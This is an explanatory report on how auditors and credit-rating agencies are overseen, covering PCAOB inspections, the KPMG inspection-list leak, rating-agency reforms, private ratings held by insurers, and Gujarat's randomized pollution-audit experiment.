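Before 2002, American auditors mostly regulated themselves. In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a programme in which one accounting firm reviewed another every three years. The reviewers examined the firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits, then gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion. A panel of outsiders, the Public Oversight Board, monitored the programme, but it could not punish anyone and its funding came from the firms' dues.

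Peer reviews of audit firms had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox studied opinions from 1997 to 2003 and found that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. But most of these firms were small. The largest firms reviewed each other and never gave one another a failing report. Audits that had led to lawsuits were the most likely to have gone wrong, but reviewers left them to a separate committee.

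In January 2000, an investigation ordered by the SEC reported more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), mostly investments that partners and staff held in companies the firm audited. The Public Oversight Board then planned special checks at other large firms, but the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' section for auditors of public companies refused to pay for them.

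The Enron scandal destroyed the oversight system's remaining credibility. Weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche completed its review of Andersen and gave the firm a clean report. The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. That July, Congress created the PCAOB by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, as SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) recalls in *Robust Financial Reporting and Effective Gatekeepers*.

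### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, and the SEC appoints its five board members. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States. The board writes the standards for those audits, subject to the SEC's approval, and inspects the firms. It can also fine firms and individual auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. Disciplinary cases normally stay secret until they end, so investors may rely on an auditor for years without knowing about the charges.

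An annual levy on public companies and broker-dealers provides most of the board's funding, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Each company pays roughly in proportion to its market value, whether inspectors praised or criticised its auditor, and it can't switch to a more lenient board. The levy therefore avoids the pressures that come with a negotiated fee. But the board depends on the SEC, which must approve its budget and the levy every year.

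PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. The board's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that inspectors choose audits partly by risk and partly by other methods, including random selection, and that the firm has no say. They read the working papers for the riskier parts of each audit and interview the auditors who did the work. If they still think something is wrong, they send the firm a written comment, to which it can reply. The firm then sees a draft report and has 30 days to respond. It can also ask the SEC to review the findings before publication.

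The public sees only part of what the board finds. A published report names the audit firm but identifies its clients only by a letter and an industry, so shareholders can't tell whether the board found fault with their own company's audit. The board must also withhold criticisms of a firm's quality controls for 12 months, and it never publishes them if the firm fixes the problems in that time, which gives firms a reason to improve. In 2024 the board made decisions on 101 reports, and in about a third of them it found that the firm had not fixed every problem.

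Secrecy makes the reports less useful to companies choosing an auditor. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in a 2010 study that companies did not seem to treat PCAOB reports as a signal of an audit firm's quality. Companies had reacted to the old peer reviews, which, unlike PCAOB reports, ended in an overall verdict.

Inspection can discourage an auditor from giving in to a client. Suppose a firm has 500 clients and inspectors pick 50 of its audits at random each year. An auditor who gives in to the same client five years in a row has about a 41% chance of having that client's audit picked at least once. Selecting audits by risk instead should raise that chance. However, inspectors read only part of each file and may miss the problem, and a finding about an unnamed client harms the firm much less than a public scandal would.

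### What the deficiency rates measure

The figure that gets the most attention is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means inspectors believe that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The overall rate was 46% in 2023. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates for the next two years, the second of them based on parts of 780 audits at 143 firms:

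| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

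A flawed audit doesn't always mean the accounts are wrong. An auditor may fail to check a warehouse properly even though all the stock is there. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Sheldon Whitehouse therefore went too far when they wrote to the board that an earlier rate meant investors "face a coin flip" when deciding whether to trust an audit. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. But the center represents the audit industry, and inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but not the company's books.

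The rates also come mostly from audits that inspectors expected to be difficult. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists deficiencies in 8 of 64 audits, and inspectors had chosen all eight for their risk. In the 2023 to 2025 inspections, they found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 KPMG audits they chose for risk (22%) and in 5 of the other 47 (11%). The 11% rate is probably closer to the rate for KPMG's ordinary audits, though the sample is small. The board warns that its selections are not representative and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

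The board itself is also hard to judge by these rates. In *Twenty Years, Forty %?* (Peirce, 2023), an SEC commissioner questioned how well the board was doing its job, citing a rate of about 40% as troubling evidence. But the rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the thoroughness of the inspectors, so a high rate could mean bad audits or thorough inspections. Better evidence comes from comparing audits that the board could inspect with audits it could not.

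### Do inspections improve audits?

Some governments, including China's and several in Europe, kept PCAOB inspectors out for years. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. All of the companies had to use auditors registered with the PCAOB. Auditors open to inspection gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

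The possibility of an inspection alone seems to make auditors stricter with the clients who pay them. The main doubt is that countries did not decide at random whether to allow foreign inspectors, and those that let them in may also have tougher courts or regulators of their own.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox avoided that problem in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) by following the same American audit firms over time. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the systems a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, the firm told more of its clients that their controls were inadequate.

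DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, so the auditors seem to have been catching real problems rather than failing more clients to protect themselves after a poor inspection. Audit fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work. The study can't show whether the firms had previously been lenient or careless, but inspections could correct either problem.

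Investors also seem to have trusted a company's earnings figures more once its auditor came under inspection, since share prices then reacted more strongly to the company's earnings announcements. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found this stronger reaction by comparing audit firms whose inspections began at different times.

Together, the three studies provide stronger evidence for public oversight than exists for most other safeguards in auditing, except perhaps firm rotation in Italy. They also apply to the conflict created by the audit fee, because the audited companies still paid the auditors in all three.

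### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

Inspections work best when the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they reviewed, and the firm's leaders were under pressure to do better. According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, the firm then hired people from the PCAOB and used them to find out which audits the board would inspect.

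Brian Sweet, who had helped lead the PCAOB's inspections of KPMG, joined the firm in 2015 and brought confidential documents with him. Senior partners soon asked him which audits the board planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, later moved to KPMG too. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at the firm, passed on the inspection lists for later years. In 2016, KPMG staff re-reviewed the workpapers for several bank audits on the list. The firm had already signed its opinions on those banks, but it could still add to the files until the deadline for closing them.

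The scheme ended in early 2017, after Wada leaked that year's final list and a KPMG partner heard about the leak and reported it. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit practice. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of fraud. An appeals court threw out the convictions in 2023 because another ruling had established that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws.

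The extra work may have improved the listed audits, but inspectors would no longer have been able to use them to judge the firm's other audits. If a firm repairs 50 audits it knows will be inspected and neglects 450 others, its deficiency rate can fall while its work gets worse. The leak also shows how inspectors can come to depend on the firms they judge, even though a levy pays their salaries. The board needs people who understand large audits, and it finds them mainly at the large firms, which are also attractive future employers for them.

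### The board since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in a budget bill. But the SEC can change the board without Congress, because it appoints the members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can remove them without giving a reason.

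Erica Williams, the board's chair, left in July 2025 at the SEC's request. By August 2026 the SEC had replaced every member except George Botic, a former head of inspections. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its levy by 18.4% to $306 million, CFO Dive reported. The chairman's pay fell by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. These cuts would not stop inspections, since the board was expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board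 Member Salaries in Historic Move*.

Discipline slowed much more sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audit work in 2025 before Williams left and only five in the rest of the year. Over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in fines for such cases came under Williams. Cases take years to prepare and a new chair may want to review them, so the slowdown could be temporary. In November 2026 the board created five specialised enforcement units and warned 97 firms that they were about to lose their registration, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases*. But in August it had announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

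Logothetis also wants inspections to focus less on "a handful of audits in isolation" and more on each firm's systems for producing good audits, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The board would also use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, though Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) adds that the board might inspect more audits as a result. Firms know a lot about their own risks, so their assessments could help inspectors choose audits well. But a firm would also gain some influence over which audits are examined, unless inspectors keep choosing enough of them at random.

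These changes make the 2025 deficiency rates harder to interpret. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, doubts the Big Four's improvement. Their rate was 8%, but extending the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over two years. Kramer puts the odds of the Big Four's latest drop arising by chance at 1 in 14,000, though that calculation can't account for changes in which audits inspectors chose.

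Kramer also notes that the board dated all four of its reports on the Big Four the same day in 2025, but that the dates in 2026 spanned nine weeks. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the board's staff had proposed, but admits this is speculation.

Some evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. The PCAOB noted in its update on the 2024 inspections that deficiency rates had been rising coming out of the pandemic, so part of the later fall may reverse that rise. Before most of the board changed, its staff had also credited the 2024 improvement to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly in 2025, which suggests that inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, though it doesn't rule out leniency towards the largest American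 firms.

When the board published its overall results in October 2026, Logothetis said it was still working out their causes. Audit committees could learn more by asking their audit firms, since the law lets a firm show its clients' committees the draft report and any findings later dropped from it.

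## Why do issuers still pay for credit ratings?

Issuers still pay for most credit ratings because the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis tried to control the conflict of interest without changing who pays. The US Senate voted for a board that would have chosen the rating agency for each new structured product, but Congress reduced the plan to a study, and the SEC never created the board. Making investors pay would bring back the free-rider problem and would not guarantee honest ratings. American life insurers now hold almost half a trillion dollars of bonds with private ratings. Investors often pay for these ratings, and recent studies suggest that many of them are too high.

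### Rules for agencies that issuers pay

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, created an SEC office that examines every registered rating agency each year. A 2009 rule already kept analysts out of fee negotiations. Rules the SEC adopted in 2014 bar anyone who works on ratings or rating methods from taking part in sales, and bar agencies from issuing ratings influenced by sales considerations.

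The SEC has enforced this separation. In 2020 Morningstar's rating agency paid $3.5 million because its analysts had marketed to potential clients. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million because its sales staff had pressed analysts rating a mortgage deal to stick to preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error. These cases show that the pressure had not gone away, but also that the office can detect it.

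Another SEC rule, Rule 17g-5, limits an agency's dependence on any one client by barring it from issuing ratings requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year (SEC, 2026). The SEC called 10% a "very high" threshold when it adopted the limit in 2007. An agency could still profit from inflating the ratings of a client just below that threshold if the chance of discovery were under about 9%, even if discovery would destroy the agency.

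Rule 17g-5 is also meant to help competitors check paid ratings. Since June 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product has had to post the information it gives that agency on a protected website, where other registered agencies can read it. Those agencies can then publish their own ratings and perhaps expose an inflated one. But they have published very few such ratings, because analysing a complex deal is expensive and nobody pays them to do it.

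European governments went further, at least formally. Since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised rating agencies directly and can fine them. The European Commission also proposed in 2011 making most issuers change agencies every few years, but the regulation that the EU passed in 2013 requires this only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securitised debt, as CDOs were. An agency can rate new re-securitisations of one originator's assets for at most four years, and the limit does not apply if at least four agencies each have more than 10% of the market. The EU has since banned most new re-securitisations, so the rule now applies to almost nothing.

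Opponents of wider rotation argued that there were too few agencies to rotate among and that a bond's grade might change just because its issuer had switched agencies. Both difficulties are real, and because of them Europe has no useful evidence on whether rotation makes ratings more accurate.

### Liability for a wrong rating

Congress also tried to make agencies liable for misleading ratings. American securities law lets investors sue experts, such as auditors, whose opinions appear with their consent in the registration statement for a public offering. If an opinion was misleading, the expert has to prove that it had reasonable grounds for giving it. An SEC rule had exempted credit ratings since 1982, but Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption in July 2010, with immediate effect.

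The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the registration statement. But SEC rules required public offerings of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to disclose any rating that was a condition of the sale. Issuers could not make that disclosure without the agencies' consent, so they could not legally sell the bonds, and the public market for these securities stalled.

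On 22 July 2010 the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against issuers that left credit ratings out of their prospectuses. The staff first allowed this for six months, then indefinitely. The law still makes agencies liable if they consent to having their ratings quoted, but issuers no longer need to quote the ratings, so agencies don't have to consent.

The agencies objected that a rating is a forecast, so an honest one may turn out wrong and still bring a lawsuit. Investors can lose far more on a single bond than an agency earns from rating it. But auditors' opinions also depend on estimates, and auditors accept liability despite the same mismatch between fees and damages. The difference in 2010 was that issuers needed the ratings at once and no agency would agree to the new terms. Congress might have had more success by limiting the damages or giving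 the market time to adjust.

Lawsuits over the old mortgage ratings cost the agencies money. In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It admitted no violation of the law but acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models. This acknowledgment is stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the embarrassing emails, because the models applied to many deals.

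Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million, roughly a quarter of its 2016 revenue. It acknowledged that it had not always followed its published standards and promised to separate its commercial staff from its analysts. The penalties were large, but they came about a decade after the ratings, by which time many of the people who had earned bonuses on those deals had presumably moved on.

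### The Franken amendment

Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill under which a board overseen by the SEC, not the issuer, would have picked the agency for each structured product's first rating. Issuers could not have asked for a particular agency, as Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board* explains, but they would still have paid for the rating and could have bought others afterwards. The board could have assigned the work at random or, according to MinnPost (2010), by a formula that gave weight to agencies' past performance.

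The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 on 13 May 2010, with 11 Republicans in favour (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*). Christopher Dodd, the Democratic senator managing the bill, opposed it. According to a news report quoted by Daily Kos at the time, he saw merit in the idea but wanted further study of its unintended consequences.

Dodd largely got his way in the final law. House and Senate negotiators told the SEC to study an assignment system first and to set one up if it judged this necessary or appropriate. The SEC staff's December 2012 report examined three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to the data-sharing programme under Rule 17g-5, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff chose none of them and recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC left an assignment system out of its 2014 rules and has never adopted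 one.

Fortune (2010) wrote that the amendment would remove agencies' incentive to lower their standards to win work, because a board would choose the agency. It would also stop issuers from shopping for the first rating. The board could still assign a bank's next deal to an agency that had given the bank a harsh grade. Researchers have since found that random assignment worked well for pollution auditors in India, though inspecting a factory is quite different from forecasting defaults.

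Critics of random assignment worried most about quality. A careless agency would get as much work as a careful one, and neither would have a commercial reason to improve. Rewarding accuracy would fix this, but the board would need to measure it. Suppose an agency rates 300 securities in a grade where 1% should default within three years. If its ratings are accurate, the expected number of defaults is three. If its ratings are inflated enough to double the default rate, the expected number is six, but by luck there would still be three or fewer about 15% of the time. Luck would matter even more in a housing crash, because many securities would default together. The board would also have to wait several years to learn which agency was better.

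Critics also feared that investors would treat the board's choice as a government endorsement and do even less checking of their own. An issuer unhappy with the assigned rating could also still pay for a more generous one. But the assigned rating would be public, so investors could compare the two and ask why they differed.

These objections are good reasons to start with a trial but weaker reasons to do nothing, because issuers don't choose agencies for their accuracy either. The SEC could have assigned agencies at random to a small share of deals and compared the grades with those on similar deals where the issuer chose the agency. It could then have learned, without waiting for defaults, whether letting issuers choose the agency they pay made the grades more generous.

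### Did ratings improve after Dodd-Frank?

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that the law lowered corporate bond ratings without making them more accurate. After it passed, agencies gave more false warnings, meaning ratings below investment grade for bonds that did not default within a year. Downgrades also became less informative, in that bond and share prices reacted less to them.

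Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. A regulator or court may punish an agency for a rating that was too high, but hardly ever for one that was too low, so an agency worried about its reputation lowers its ratings regardless of the evidence. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which fits this explanation because Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there.

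This is a useful warning that heavier penalties can replace one bias with another. But the study covers corporate bonds, whose ratings had performed fairly well, and not the structured products that had failed. It also ends before the SEC adopted most of its rules in 2014, so it measures the effect of threatened lawsuits and regulation better than the effect of separating sales from analysis.

### Agencies that investors pay

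Some agencies never stopped charging investors, so researchers can compare the two payment models. In a 2013 comparison of Moody's with the subscriber-paid agency Rapid Ratings, Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia found that Moody's was slower to react to bad news but that its ratings were more stable. Some investors want stability, because a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds has to sell when a bond's rating falls below that grade, and may regret the sale if the rating soon recovers. Part of the delay may therefore reflect what investors wanted, but their preference for stability can't easily explain why Moody's was most generous at the edge of investment grade.

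In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014), Han Xia studied how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors at the time, began rating the same company. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Becker and Milbourn had found the reverse when Fitch gained market share. Unlike Fitch, Egan-Jones did not compete with S&P for issuers' fees, but it could hurt S&P's reputation by exposing poor ratings. However, Egan-Jones did not pick companies at random, and it may have begun covering them when their finances were attracting more attention from everyone, including S&P.

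If Xia is right, a few investor-paid agencies could improve the whole market without replacing issuer payment, but keeping them in business is difficult. Two small agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, relied on subscriptions until new owners took over in 2010. Their successors, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar Credit Ratings, moved towards charging issuers to compete with the big agencies on structured products. According to the SEC, both asked for exemptions from the 10% rule because a few banks dominated the market they were entering. The SEC granted the exemptions and extended each one twice because it wanted more competition. This helped the agencies move to issuer payment, but it also relaxed a safeguard against the dependence on clients that issuer payment creates.

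### Private ratings and the insurers who buy them

Egan-Jones is now at the centre of a dispute about private credit, the loans that companies raise directly from investors such as insurers and investment funds instead of through banks or public bond markets. The agency gives many of these loans a private letter rating, which usually only the client and a few others see. Egan-Jones says that, unlike other agencies, it is paid mainly by investors. It has still been accused of inflating ratings, as have the other agencies that issue private ratings.

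An insurer needs ratings because regulators use them to decide how much capital it must hold against losses. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives the example of a $100 million bond. A life insurer must set aside about $1.5 million if the bond is rated BBB, but more than twice as much if it is rated BB+, which is two notches lower and just below investment grade. With the higher rating, the insurer can pay out the difference to its owners or use it to grow, while its policyholders bear some of the extra risk. An insurer that pays for a private rating is therefore paying for a judgment of its own safety, much as an issuer does.

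In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) studied bonds that American life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds had grown tenfold since 2017, to $478 billion. Each year, 0.43% of the privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. After adjusting for differences between the bonds, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high on average, and about three notches too high for the safer grades.

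Insurers seem to have known that private ratings understated risk. They received about 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds with the same grade, partly because private bonds are harder to sell. The difference in defaults almost disappeared when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, so the price already reflected the risk that the rating had missed. Use of private ratings also grew most at insurers that faced the largest increases in required capital under a reform announced in 2017. The reform should not have had this effect if insurers wanted private ratings only to keep borrowers' finances confidential, as many say.

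Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 by a different method. They counted how often insurers had to write down the value of a bond because of expected credit losses. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be written down as publicly rated ones with the same grade, which implies that the private ratings were two to three notches too high.

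KBRA replied within a day or so through three of its executives, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They objected that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, that the study counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions, and that its data do not identify which agency rated which bond. They added that even if the study were right, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5% of what they have.

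The point about missing names is sound, since a few lax agencies could produce the whole result. The point about write-downs is weaker now that Drexler and Polacek have found a gap in defaults too. But the two studies disagree about which grades are most affected. Cox and colleagues note that Columbia's strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of private ratings, while Drexler and Polacek find inflation mainly among the safer grades and none among the riskier ones. Their sample contains just 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, so the details could easily change. The capital figure comes from fairly calm years and might be less reassuring in a recession.

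Neither study can cleanly separate investor payment from issuer payment, because borrowers pay for some private ratings and KBRA takes fees from both issuers and insurers. The results still show that rating inflation can occur where many investors pay, if regulation gives those investors a reason to want high ratings.

Regulators had an earlier warning in a report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the American states' insurance rules. The report compared the grades NAIC staff had given 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private rating was higher for 80% of them and lower for 4%, according to Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, submitted to ESMA. The average rise was 2.74 notches overall, about three at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. When Fitch cited the figures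 in May 2025, KBRA accused it of relying on unsound research to win business. By then the NAIC had withdrawn the report for "further editorial work", and it has not published a new version.

The 109 securities were not a random sample. An insurer that already has a grade from the NAIC's staff has little reason to buy a private rating unless it expects a better one. Ratings shopping alone could therefore produce much of the gap, though that would be little comfort to policyholders.

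### What regulators have done about private ratings

One doubt about Egan-Jones is whether it has enough analysts. The agency said it rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That is about three deals per analyst every week, not counting updates to old ratings. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that the SEC was also investigating whether senior executives had improperly influenced ratings for commercial reasons. Michael Brawer, a former chief risk officer, alleges that the firm pressed analysts to change ratings to win clients and then fired him for trying to raise his concerns with regulators. Egan-Jones denies this (Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of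 His Own* (2025)).

In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the 10% rule. One insurer had asked for so many ratings late in 2025 that Egan-Jones expected this client to exceed the limit for the year. Egan-Jones called the insurer's request unusual and unlikely to recur. The SEC replied that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and already had a varied business, unlike KBRA and Morningstar when they received their exemptions. It also thought keeping ratings private increased the risk of undue influence, because outsiders can't challenge a rating they never see. In August the SEC turned down the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government securities, which it had lost the right to do in 2013. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to address any concerns and stressed that its existing registrations, including the one for rating companies, were unaffected.

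The NAIC has addressed the problem through the insurers that use the ratings. Since 2022 insurers have had to give its staff the report behind each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without a report has been treated as roughly CCC, whatever its rating. From January 2026 regulators can contest a rating they think does not reasonably reflect the risk. The NAIC is also developing a way to test agencies' ratings, and might bar agencies with persistent problems from the system. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that in September the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Warren.

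When the NAIC's staff contest a rating, they may compare the bond's yield with the yields of other bonds in the same grade. Drexler and Polacek's results suggest this check is sensible, since the interest buyers demanded predicted defaults much better than the private grades did. The check depends on insurers continuing to report honest prices for bonds that seldom trade.

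## What happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

The United States never created the board that the Franken amendment proposed for assigning rating agencies, but the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea with the auditors who measure factory pollution. Auditors reported far more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them, and the worst polluters cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell from it how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. Having an outside body appoint auditors also works only if enough auditors want the job. A central body appoints the auditors of most English councils, yet only 1% of local bodies published their audited accounts for 2022/23 on time.

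### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons and sample the waste water and chimney gases (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

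The system already had some of the safeguards that financial auditing relies on. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban a firm that filed false reports. But factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the samples.

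### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly chose about half the factories for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
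- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

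Auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. If each factory visit has a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who invents the readings at ten factories has an 89% chance of being checked at least once.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors, so the researchers could compare their reports with the factories' actual emissions.

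### Readings just below the limit

The clearest example is soot and dust from factory boilers, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where factories hired the auditor, 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors reported 7% of these factories as over the limit, but 59% actually were.

The auditors also overstated pollution at some very clean factories. The repeat measurements included more very low readings than the audit reports did. An auditor who wanted to please a clean factory had no reason to make it look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. The false readings therefore seem to reflect too little effort as well as a wish to please the client.

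Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the factories the researchers assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

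About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which is less precise than the published result. The difference was also partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

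The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those far above the limit, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

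### Which change made the difference?

The experiment is strong evidence that the four changes worked in combination, but it can't show how much each contributed. There were too few factories to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would probably fail alone. An auditor whom nobody checks could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. Checks would do less if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

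Some separate evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at factories under the new system, but not at the other factories. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the researchers introduced the bonuses everywhere in the new system at once.

Higher pay alone probably did not make the auditors honest. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. On average, an auditor who invented the readings would still have earned more than one who measured, at least until somebody checked.

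The experiment is therefore weak support for changing only who pays. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would make only that change if nobody repeated the evaluators' tests.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A second team can sample the same chimney days later by the same method and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. The colleges that did the checking in Gujarat were not allowed to audit factories of this kind themselves, so they had little reason to favour the factories or the auditors. Credit ratings cannot be checked this quickly, and financial audits are somewhere in between. A second auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but learning a large company's books takes much longer than sampling its waste water, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for several years at a time.

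They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### From experiment to law

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice. The factories pay again, but at a fixed price. Because they control neither the choice of auditor nor the fee, they lose most of the power that usually comes with paying.

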